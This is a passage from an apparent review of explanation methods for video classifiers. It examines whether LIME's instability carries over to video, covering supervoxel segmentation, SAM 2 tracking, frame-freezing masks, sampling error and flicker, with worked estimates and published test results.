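|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44% | 49% | 24% |
| 100 | 56% | 63% | 36% |
| 500 | 77% | 81% | 62% |

In 38% of the clips, LIME chose a different top supervoxel with 500 samples than with 1,000. Two runs of 1,000 samples would probably disagree less often, since neither would have the larger error of the 500-sample run. The gap between images and video could also be due to differences in the segmentation method (Quickshift for the images, SLIC supervoxels for the clips), the networks or the datasets.

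Many of the changes at the top of the ranking were probably swaps between supervoxels of similar importance. When Hartley and colleagues deleted supervoxels in order of their scores, C3D stopped recognising the action after losing 5.9% of them with the 500-sample ranking and 5.5% with the 1,000-sample ranking. The difference should have been larger if the 500-sample run had often ranked an unimportant supervoxel first.

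### Methods that leave out a step of LIME

Before REVEX, Gaya-Morey and colleagues applied LIME to space and time separately. They hid parts of the picture to get spatial scores and parts of the timeline to get temporal scores, then merged the two. This avoids dividing the video into segments jointly across space and time, but it still uses random samples and a surrogate. With a 7-by-7 grid and four stretches of time, for example, LIME would estimate 53 scores instead of 196.

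The results got worse as clips varied more over time. If a ball on the left matters early and a bat on the right matters late, the spatial scores mark both places and the temporal scores mark both moments. The merged map therefore also highlights the left late and the right early, when neither mattered.

*SWAG-V*, by Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, scores supervoxels by their gradients, so it needs no random samples, replaced segments or surrogate model. It divides the clip into supervoxels with SLIC and gives each one the average gradient of its pixels, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in them. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. An explanation took between 0.3 and 0.7 seconds, while a method based on optimized masks took 75 seconds for the network C3D and 124 for R(2+1)D.

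The supervoxels still affect the results. When Hartley and colleagues used more of them, the deletion score improved but the insertion score got worse, so they settled on 120 as the best compromise. Their preferred version also uses the gradients to draw the supervoxels, so two networks can get different supervoxels for the same clip.

AOSA, by Uchiyama and colleagues (2023), hides a patch that follows the optical flow and records how much the prediction changes. AOSA-SGL hides one patch at a time, so it doesn't need random combinations of segments or a surrogate to separate their effects. Following the motion didn't clearly help in the REVEX tests. Averaged over networks and datasets, the fixed blocks of Video SOS had a better deletion score than AOSA (0.34 against 0.40) and a slightly worse insertion score (0.60 against 0.62). Gaya-Morey and colleagues add that hiding a patch that follows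 an object through the entire clip can't show when the object mattered.

STEP, the method that Li and colleagues propose, has no segments and no surrogate. It searches for a mask $M$, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel of every frame, that keeps a fraction $v$ of the clip and blurs the rest:

$$M_v=\arg\max_{M:\ \text{mean}(M)=v} f\big(M\odot\xi+(1-M)\odot\tilde\xi\,\big),$$

where $\xi$ is the clip, $\tilde\xi$ is its blurred version and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Without further constraints, the search can find scattered pixels that fool the network. STEP therefore adds a penalty that favours regions built from small ellipsoids in space and time, so that the mask changes smoothly from frame to frame. It repeats the search for 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the clip and adds up the four masks.

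STEP removes the dependence on segment borders, but the size and shape of its ellipsoids influence the result. Its search also requires the network's gradients, while LIME can explain a classifier that returns only probabilities.

### Tracked objects from SAM 2

Paiva and colleagues put SAM 2's segments into the REVEX procedure and compared them with SLIC supervoxels on 30 videos from Kinetics 400, using the same three networks.

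| Test and segments | TANet | TPN | TimeSformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion with SLIC (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Insertion with SAM 2 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Deletion with SLIC (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Deletion with SAM 2 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

SAM 2 scored worse than SLIC on deletion for every network and did not beat it on insertion for any network. These scores don't support the claim of "more faithful and interpretable explanations" in the paper's abstract. They also don't support Paiva (2025), who calls the explanations superior to those of baseline methods in a bachelor's thesis also titled *Here Comes the SAM*.

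Paiva and colleagues reply that these tests favour small segments over whole objects. That could explain the deletion scores, since smaller supervoxels also improved deletion in *SWAG-V*. But smaller supervoxels made insertion worse there, so SAM 2's larger segments should have had an advantage on insertion, and they didn't.

Paiva and colleagues also offer examples as evidence. For a clip of tap dancing, LIME highlighted only the shoes with SLIC segments and the whole dancer with SAM 2 segments. They consider the whole dancer closer to how the network decides, because tap dancing involves the entire body, but the example can't show whether they are right. If the network relied on the shoes, the SLIC explanation would be more accurate, and a single segment for the dancer would hide that.

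Two details make the experiment harder to interpret. Paiva and colleagues filled hidden segments with black and describe this as consistent with REVEX, although Video LIME uses blur because black had worked badly. They also use the same letter, $N$, for the number of supervoxels and the number of samples. If the two numbers were equal, the regression would have fewer samples than unknowns.

SAM 2 was also slow. It often took several hours to process a 300-frame video on a powerful consumer graphics card, so the researchers dropped every other frame.

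### Freezing frames instead of hiding them

Blurring or blackening a supervoxel removes an object's appearance and its movement together. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) uses a separate mask for each. The appearance mask sets which pixels stay sharp. The motion mask has one value per frame, and each dropped frame is replaced by a copy of the nearest kept frame. The object then stays visible but stops moving, so a fall in the probability suggests that the movement mattered to the prediction.

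They fit both masks at the same time using the network's gradients, much as STEP does. When a network has separate outputs for nouns (such as "plate") and verbs (such as "put down"), the noun output guides the appearance mask and the verb output guides the motion mask.

On 9,385 kitchen clips from EPIC-Kitchens-55, the motion mask kept 24.5% of the frames for a network called TSM, and removing the evidence in those frames changed the prediction in 62% of clips. With STEP plus a motion mask, the prediction changed in only 21% of clips, although STEP had selected 90% of the frames. On another kitchen dataset, EGTEA Gaze+, the mask kept an average of 0.8 of 8 frames for the verb "wash", and the network's confidence stayed at about 90%. The network may therefore recognise washing from a still picture, and Vasu and colleagues recommend testing this directly.

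The method did less well on Something-Something V2, where timing matters most. Keeping only the selected frames preserved TSM's prediction in 13% of clips. STEP with a motion mask reached 93%, but it kept 87% of the frames. Because the networks for this dataset have no separate verb output, Vasu and colleagues steered the motion mask towards frames with a lot of optical flow instead. They also acknowledge that the two masks are not perfectly separate, since the noun output affects the motion mask and the verb output affects the appearance mask.

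*Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (Wijayasingha, 2026) measures how much different replacements for missing frames change a network's predicted probabilities. The table gives the average change as a Jensen–Shannon divergence multiplied by 10,000, where zero means no change.

| Replacement for a missing frame | UCF101 | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the previous kept frame | 3.6 | 107.6 |
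| Copy of the next kept frame | 3.7 | 116.3 |
| Blend of neighbouring frames | 4.2 | 143.6 |
| Black | 10.6 | 189.7 |
| Mean of the available frames | 10.9 | 187.4 |

Copying from a neighbouring frame disturbed the networks least on both datasets, which is an advantage when the clip should stay realistic. But neighbouring frames often look nearly the same, so a copy can leave in place the evidence it was meant to remove, just as a patch of snow filled with its mean colour can still look like snow.

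Wijayasingha's method searches for small sets of frames that preserve the prediction on their own. It removes frames one at a time, each time choosing the frame whose removal lowers the probability least. It then restores them in reverse order until the probability is within 10% of the original. To find further sets, it repeats the search on the unused frames. For a clip of 16 frames, this takes 135 runs of the network, with no random samples and no surrogate.

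Most of the sets for UCF101 contained a single frame, so those predictions hardly depended on movement. On Something-Something V2, the network V-JEPA 2 had an average of 3.6 separate sets per clip, each enough on its own for the prediction. Such redundancy can make LIME's scores misleadingly small, as happens when a shape is split into parts and the classifier needs only one of them.

### Models that answer questions about videos

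*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) applies Shapley values to video-language models, including LLaVA-Video, VideoLLaMA2 and InternVideo, which take a video and a written question as input. It scores both the frames and the text of the question and answers, so a reader can compare the contributions of the video and the text.

The frames contributed much less than the text. In VideoLLaMA2 and InternVideo, the frames' scores were often negative. For one question about a cup of water, the frames that showed the cup counted against the model's answer. In another example, a frame that showed the object the question was about scored close to zero. The scores looked more sensible for a question about an object that moved, where frames from the start and end of the movement supported the answer, but that question required comparing only two frames.

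A relevant frame can get a low score even if the model used the video. If eight frames show the same cup and any one of them is enough, their Shapley values split the credit eight ways. Adding up the scores of all the frames would reveal this, because splitting the credit doesn't change the total. This redundancy can't explain the negative scores, which are better evidence that something other than the relevant frames influenced the answer.

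## Whether the instability carries over to video

Soon after the first attempts to use LIME on video, Hiley, Preece and Hicks (2019) suggested in *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks* that it would be unstable there. They attributed the instability of image explanations to segmentation and expected the same from "any 3D segmentation adapted for video inputs". They made this point in one sentence and ran no experiment to test it.

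No published study appears to have tested the claim properly since. A proper test would run LIME repeatedly on the same clip with the same segments and number of samples, then divide the clip into different segments and compare the results. Until someone does that, the instability of video explanations is inferred from how LIME works, not measured.

Two experiments come close to testing whether the instability carries over to video. When Paiva and colleagues replaced SLIC supervoxels with tracked objects, the highlight in a tap-dancing clip grew from the shoes to the whole dancer. The explanation seems to depend on the segmentation, but each method was run only once, so sampling noise could also explain the change. Hartley and colleagues kept the supervoxels fixed and found that runs with 500 and 1,000 samples disagreed about the top supervoxel in 38% of clips. In 13% of clips, the top supervoxel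 from the 500-sample run wasn't among the top five from the 1,000-sample run, compared with 5% and 2% for the two image networks. If the runs drew their samples separately, the scores from two 1,000-sample runs would differ by about 18% less than these did.

The case for expecting instability in video rests on four premises:

1. Video LIME uses the same estimator as image LIME, so its scores have the same kind of sampling error.
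2. A clip needs either more segments than a picture, which makes the scores small compared with the error, or coarser segments, which tell the user less.
3. Cutting a clip in time adds settings with no agreed values, and different settings lead to different limit explanations.
4. Hiding parts of a clip creates flicker and false motion that the classifier never met in training.

### The same sampling error

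Gaya-Morey and colleagues changed only the segmentation when they adapted LIME to video. The regression still uses on/off vectors and probabilities, whether a segment covers part of one picture or part of sixteen frames. The standard error of a score is therefore still about $2s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the typical gap between the classifier's output and the surrogate's, so two runs will differ unless the surrogate fits perfectly.

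This much is close to certain, but the size of the error depends on $s$, which could be larger or smaller for video networks than for image networks. The surrogate's $R^2$ would help to estimate $s$, but none was reported for the tests of Video LIME.

The remedies for sampling error also carry over to video. Drawing more samples, testing whether two segments' scores are far enough apart, and refitting the surrogate to resampled data all use the same kinds of segment vectors and network outputs as they do for images. Refitting is especially attractive for video because it doesn't require running the network again. The shared estimator therefore gives good reason to expect noisy video explanations at the default settings, but these remedies could reduce the noise.

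Some questions about video don't need random samples. If the user only wants to know when the evidence appeared, each frame can be a segment, and a clip of 8 frames has only 256 on/off combinations. LIME could run the model on all of them and get the limit explanation exactly, with fewer runs than its usual 1,000.

Longer clips can often be shortened first. *MoCKEFA* (Wijayasingha, 2026) merges neighbouring frames as long as one of them can replace the whole group without changing the network's output much. In one example, 16 frames became five groups, which reduced the number of combinations from 65,536 to 32. Wijayasingha uses the groups to calculate Shapley values, but they would work just as well for LIME.

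### More segments, or coarser ones

Suppose a picture has 60 segments, and a clip gets the same spatial detail in each of four stretches of time. That makes 240 segments. If the scores still add up to the same total, the average score falls to a quarter of its size. To keep the same ratio of score to error, the error also has to fall to a quarter, and because it shrinks with the square root of the number of samples,

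$$n = 1000\times\left(\frac{240}{60}\right)^2 = 16{,}000 .$$

For each of these samples, the network must process a whole clip. In tests by Hartley and colleagues, C3D, a small network by current standards, took 1.0 second to process 50 samples of 16 frames each. At that speed, 1,000 samples take 20 seconds and 16,000 take more than five minutes.

The alternative is to keep 60 segments and make them coarser. Four stretches of time would then have 15 regions each. In a frame of 224 by 224 pixels, each region would be about as large as a square 58 pixels wide, which could easily contain a ball, the hand that throws it and some of the background. Gaya-Morey and colleagues likewise write that video explanations generally need more samples unless the regions are enlarged.

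The figure of 16,000 depends on three assumptions:

- The average score shrinks in proportion to the number of segments. This holds when the evidence is spread over the clip. If a ball decides the prediction and fits in one supervoxel under both segmentations, its score can stay the same.
- The misfit $s$ stays the same. Finer segments can reduce it, for instance by making the outputs vary less between samples.
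- The user cares about average segments. Someone who only wants to know the strongest segment may need far fewer samples.

Video LIME's test results give good reason to doubt that the problem is always this severe. The method used about 200 supervoxels and only 1,000 samples. With $s=0.2$ and supervoxel scores that add up to 0.9, each score would have a standard error of 0.014, about three times the average score of 0.0045, so most of the ranking would be noise. Yet Video LIME had the best deletion and insertion scores of the ten methods on all three networks.

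Video LOCO hides one supervoxel at a time, so it has no sampling error from random combinations. It used the same kind of supervoxels and the same blur as Video LIME, but had clearly worse deletion scores on all three networks. Testing supervoxels in combination therefore improved Video LIME's scores more than any noise from the random samples worsened them.

These results don't show that Video LIME's explanations are repeatable. Deletion and insertion scores depend heavily on a few strong segments, and averaging over many videos hides differences between runs. On images, changing the random seed altered LIME's maps considerably but barely affected the insertion score. The same could be true of video, where a few supervoxels could consistently rank at the top while the order below them changes from run to run.

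### An action spread over eight segments

Evidence in a video can be spread thinly over time. Suppose a somersault passes through eight segments and a classifier needs every stage of the movement to recognise it, so its output is 1 when all eight segments are visible and 0 otherwise. LIME shows each segment with probability one half, so the whole somersault is visible in one sample out of 256 on average, or about 4 in 1,000.

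With equal sample weights, the limit score of a segment is the average change in the output when that segment goes from hidden to visible, over all settings of the other segments. Here, the change is 1 if the other seven are all visible and 0 in every other case. Each segment therefore scores

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^7=\frac1{128}\approx0.008 .$$

Now suppose the classifier outputs 1 whenever at least one of the eight segments is visible. Showing a segment then changes the output only if the other seven are all hidden. If a fair coin decides whether each segment is shown, the other seven are as likely to be all hidden as all visible, so the score is again 1/128.

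When the classifier needs every segment, LIME gives each one a small score, because a random sample is nearly always missing some other segment and adding one rarely changes the outcome. The scores are also small when any one segment is enough, because the sample nearly always contains another already. A user who sees eight tiny scores therefore can't tell whether the classifier needed all eight stages of the somersault or just any one of them.

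The average output can distinguish the two cases, because it is close to 0 when the classifier needs the whole input and close to 1 when any part of it is enough. LIME already records the outputs, so showing their average next to the heat map would require no extra runs of the classifier.

Rules between these extremes give much larger scores:

| What the classifier needs | When one segment matters | Score of each segment | Average output |
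|---|---|---|---|
| All eight segments | The other seven are visible | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Any one segment | The other seven are hidden | 0.008 | 0.996 |
| Any four segments | Exactly three others are visible | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Nothing in particular: each adds an eighth | Always | 0.125 | 0.50 |

With 1,000 samples, the standard error for the somersault is about 0.004, half the score. The eight scores rise and fall together because they all come from the few samples that show the complete movement. If two samples show it, each segment scores about 0.004, and if seven do, about 0.014. In about 2% of runs, none of the random samples shows the complete movement.

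Irrelevant segments can also score highly by chance. Suppose four altered copies show the whole somersault. Any other segment has a 1 in 16 chance of being visible in all four, which would give it about as high a score as the segments that matter. In a clip with 200 segments, that would happen to about 12 of the 192 irrelevant ones. The top 20 would then contain the somersault and a random selection of background segments, which would change in the next run.

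Real networks seem to lie between the extremes, at least for whole frames. In tests by Wijayasingha on Something-Something V2, TimeSformer needed an average of 2.8 of its 8 frames to keep its prediction, and a clip contained an average of 1.9 separate sets of frames that were each enough. Take a clip with two such sets of three frames. A frame matters when the other two in its set are visible and the other set is incomplete, so if hiding frames had the same effect as copying neighbours over them, its score would be

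$$\frac14\times\frac78\approx0.22 .$$

That is about ten times the standard error with 1,000 samples, so frame-level explanations of this network could be quite stable. But the scores would shrink again if LIME also cut each frame into many regions and the network needed several of them.

Redundancy may be the greater problem for datasets such as UCF101, where the network MC3-18 kept its prediction with an average of 1.1 frames out of 16. If any one of the 16 frames were enough, LIME would give each a score of about 0.00003. The explanation would then show almost no evidence for the prediction, even though the prediction would survive the removal of any 15 frames.

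More accurate networks might be harder to explain in this way. V-JEPA 2 was right on 67% of the Something-Something clips and had 3.6 sufficient sets per clip, while TimeSformer was right on 48% and had 1.9. But two networks are too few to establish a pattern, and V-JEPA 2's sets were also chosen from twice as many frames.

### Choices about time

To segment a photograph, a user chooses an algorithm and a few settings, usually the defaults. For a video, the user must also decide how long a segment should last and how much weight to give distance in time relative to distance within the frame. There is no standard for either choice. Gaya-Morey and colleagues say they chose their settings heuristically and leave finding the best values to future work.

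Other methods replace this choice with a different one. In Wijayasingha's grouping method, a threshold for how much the output may change determines the number of groups. *STAA* (2024) avoids supervoxels by applying LIME separately to single frames taken at regular intervals, using an image network. The user then has to choose the number of frames, and more frames give finer detail in time but take longer to compute. Explaining frames one by one also leaves out motion.

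Using tracked objects as segments removes some of these choices. The tracker sets where each object begins and ends, so the user no longer has to balance colour, distance and time. But a single score for an object's whole time on screen doesn't show when the object mattered. Cutting each track into shorter pieces would recover the timing, but the user would then have to choose how long the pieces should be.

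More settings don't necessarily make a method less stable, because its explanations may barely depend on them. Li and colleagues tested this for STEP, their mask-based method, by varying the length of the small ellipsoids that shape its masks. On UCF101 with the network R(2+1)D, lengths from 5 to 14 frames gave average insertion scores between 0.78 and 0.81. On Something-Something V2, the average scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.39. The length hardly affected average quality on either dataset, but individual explanations may still have changed a lot.

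Sometimes the user's question also determines how long the segments should be. A sports coach who wants to know which second of a dive led to a low score has a good reason to use one-second segments. Otherwise, users can combine several segmentations, as they can for images. Li and colleagues did this with XRAI, a gradient-based method, by dividing the same clip at six levels, from 50 supervoxels to 1,200. XRAI did well on insertion, but they note that the supervoxels still limited how closely it followed changes over time.

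Time therefore does add arbitrary choices, and because of how LIME works, different choices can change the explanation it converges to as the number of samples grows. How much these explanations differ for real clips is unknown.

### Flicker and false motion

A photograph may look odd when LIME hides part of it, but hiding part of a video can also add sudden changes over time, because a segment that ends partway through the clip can abruptly appear or vanish. If a clip is divided into a 7 by 7 grid of squares with four layers in time, and each square is equally likely to be shown or hidden in each layer, about half of the 49 squares will switch between their original content and the replacement at each of the three boundaries between layers. A network trained to recognise movement could respond to these switches as it would to real movement.

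Segments that follow an object have the opposite problem. If LIME covers a rolling ball with a grey patch of the same shape, the patch moves along the ball's path. This hides the ball's appearance but preserves its movement, so a classifier that relies on movement may give the same answer as before.

Several researchers have designed their methods around this danger. In *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019) wanted to show a video network one frame at a time, so they filled the rest of the clip with copies of that frame. They avoided black frames because the sudden change to black would "create false temporal information". Vasu and colleagues add that shuffled frames create movements that never happened and that blended frames leave ghost images. Both papers give these problems as reasons for their designs, but neither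 measures the effects.

Copying frames isn't neutral either. The network used by Hiley and colleagues recognised a clip of pull-ups, but when they froze the clip at four different frames, the network predicted wall push-ups for one, a golf swing for another, and a weightlifting exercise for the other two. Wijayasingha points out that interpolating a missing frame can put back the evidence that the explanation was meant to remove, because a good interpolation program can work out where a ball and a hand must have been.

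When Wijayasingha replaced missing frames in UCF101 clips with black, the network's internal representation of the clips shifted more than a hundred times as far as it did with copies of earlier frames (5.09 against 0.04, on a standard distance measure multiplied by 10,000). On Something-Something V2, where movement matters more, black frames shifted it only about 1.6 times as far as copies did (19.9 against 12.3). Black frames therefore disturb a network more than copies do, but these measurements don't show whether the cause is the flicker, the unusual colour or the missing content.

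Li and colleagues found a related effect within frames. They deleted 20% of a clip's pixels, either at random or in the areas an explanation had marked as most important. Random deletion left the clip easier for a person to recognise but lowered the network's output more. They conclude that scattered gaps can mislead a network even in unimportant places. R(2+1)D, which processes space and time together, also seemed more sensitive to changes in the input than a network that reads the frames one after another, so the size of the problem probably depends on the network's design.

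It is less obvious that flicker makes explanations unstable. Suppose every switch between a visible and a hidden block lowers the probability by 0.005. The grid has 147 places where one block follows another, and about half of them switch in a typical sample, for an average loss of 0.37. But with equal sample weights, whether two blocks differ is uncorrelated with whether either one is visible. The flicker therefore doesn't change any limit score and only adds to the surrogate's misfit:

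$$\frac{0.005}{2}\sqrt{147}\approx0.03,\qquad \sqrt{0.2^2+0.03^2}\approx0.202 .$$

Steady, evenly spread flicker does almost no harm to the ranking. It lowers the classifier's probability by more than a third, but the standard error rises by only 1%.

Flicker harms the explanation when it pushes the classifier's output close to zero regardless of which regions LIME hides. All the scores are then small and depend on the few samples in which the classifier still recognises something. Gaya-Morey and colleagues had this problem when they tried filling hidden regions with black. Flicker also harms the explanation if the classifier mistakes certain switches for a particular action, such as a flash or a sudden cut.

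Their remedy of blurring the hidden regions and fading the edges is the best objection to the premise. Vasu and colleagues also prefer blur within frames because it keeps the coarse layout of the scene and stays closer to the network's training data. But blur leaves large movements visible. A blurred person doing a somersault still visibly turns over, so LIME may give a low score to the movement that decided the prediction. A stronger blur removes more of the movement but makes the switches more abrupt.

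### The classifier's own choice of frames and crops

Video networks rarely process a whole video, so researchers have to choose which frames and crops to use. In the tests by Gaya-Morey and colleagues, TimeSformer took 8 frames and the other two networks took 80, with three crops of the picture for each. Hartley and colleagues always took the 16 frames at the centre of a video in their tests of *SWAG-V*, while Li and colleagues divided each clip into 16 parts and took one frame from each.

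Picking a video's frames at random adds a source of variation that ordinary image explanations don't have. Suppose a program divides a ten-second video of 300 frames into 16 parts, each about 19 frames long, and picks one frame at random from each. If the moment when a ball leaves a bowler's hand lasts 6 frames and falls within one part, the network receives a frame showing it only about a third of the time. The rest of the time, the explanation can't highlight the release because it isn't in the network's input.

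Even with the same segmentation settings, a small shift in where the clip starts can change the scores. Suppose an action lasts from frame 5 to frame 8, the classifier needs all four frames, and each block lasts four frames. The action fits exactly into the second block, which scores 1. If the clip starts one frame later, the action moves to frames 4 to 7 and spans the first two blocks, which each score 0.5.

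The effect depends on when the program picks the frames. If it picks them once for all the samples, each run explains a slightly different input, and drawing more samples won't make the runs agree. If it picks new frames for every sample, the choice adds noise to the outputs. With a misfit of 0.2 and frame noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error rises by about 12%, and drawing more samples still reduces it.

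This source of variation is easy to remove by saving the frames and crops used for the original prediction and reusing them for every sample. The explanation then applies to what the network processed. Using several crops is not a problem if the classifier averages their outputs, because the limit explanation of an average is the average of the limit explanations when the segments are the same. A user who wants to explain the whole video rather than one selection of frames should repeat the explanation with several selections and look at the spread.

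### What a direct test would take

The missing experiment wouldn't be difficult. For images, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* keeps the input, classifier, segments and settings fixed, draws new samples for each run, and averages the Spearman correlation over all pairs of runs. A video study could do the same with the frames and crops also fixed. It should also explain single images using the same number of segments as the video, because otherwise a difference between the two might come only from the number of segments.

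Ten runs on each of 30 clips, with 1,000 samples per run, would take 300,000 passes, or less than two hours at C3D's speed in 2019. Testing whether the explanations depend on the segmentation would take longer, because each segmentation needs enough samples for its own runs to agree before it can be compared with another. With 16,000 samples per run, ten runs on each of the 30 clips would take about 27 hours per segmentation.
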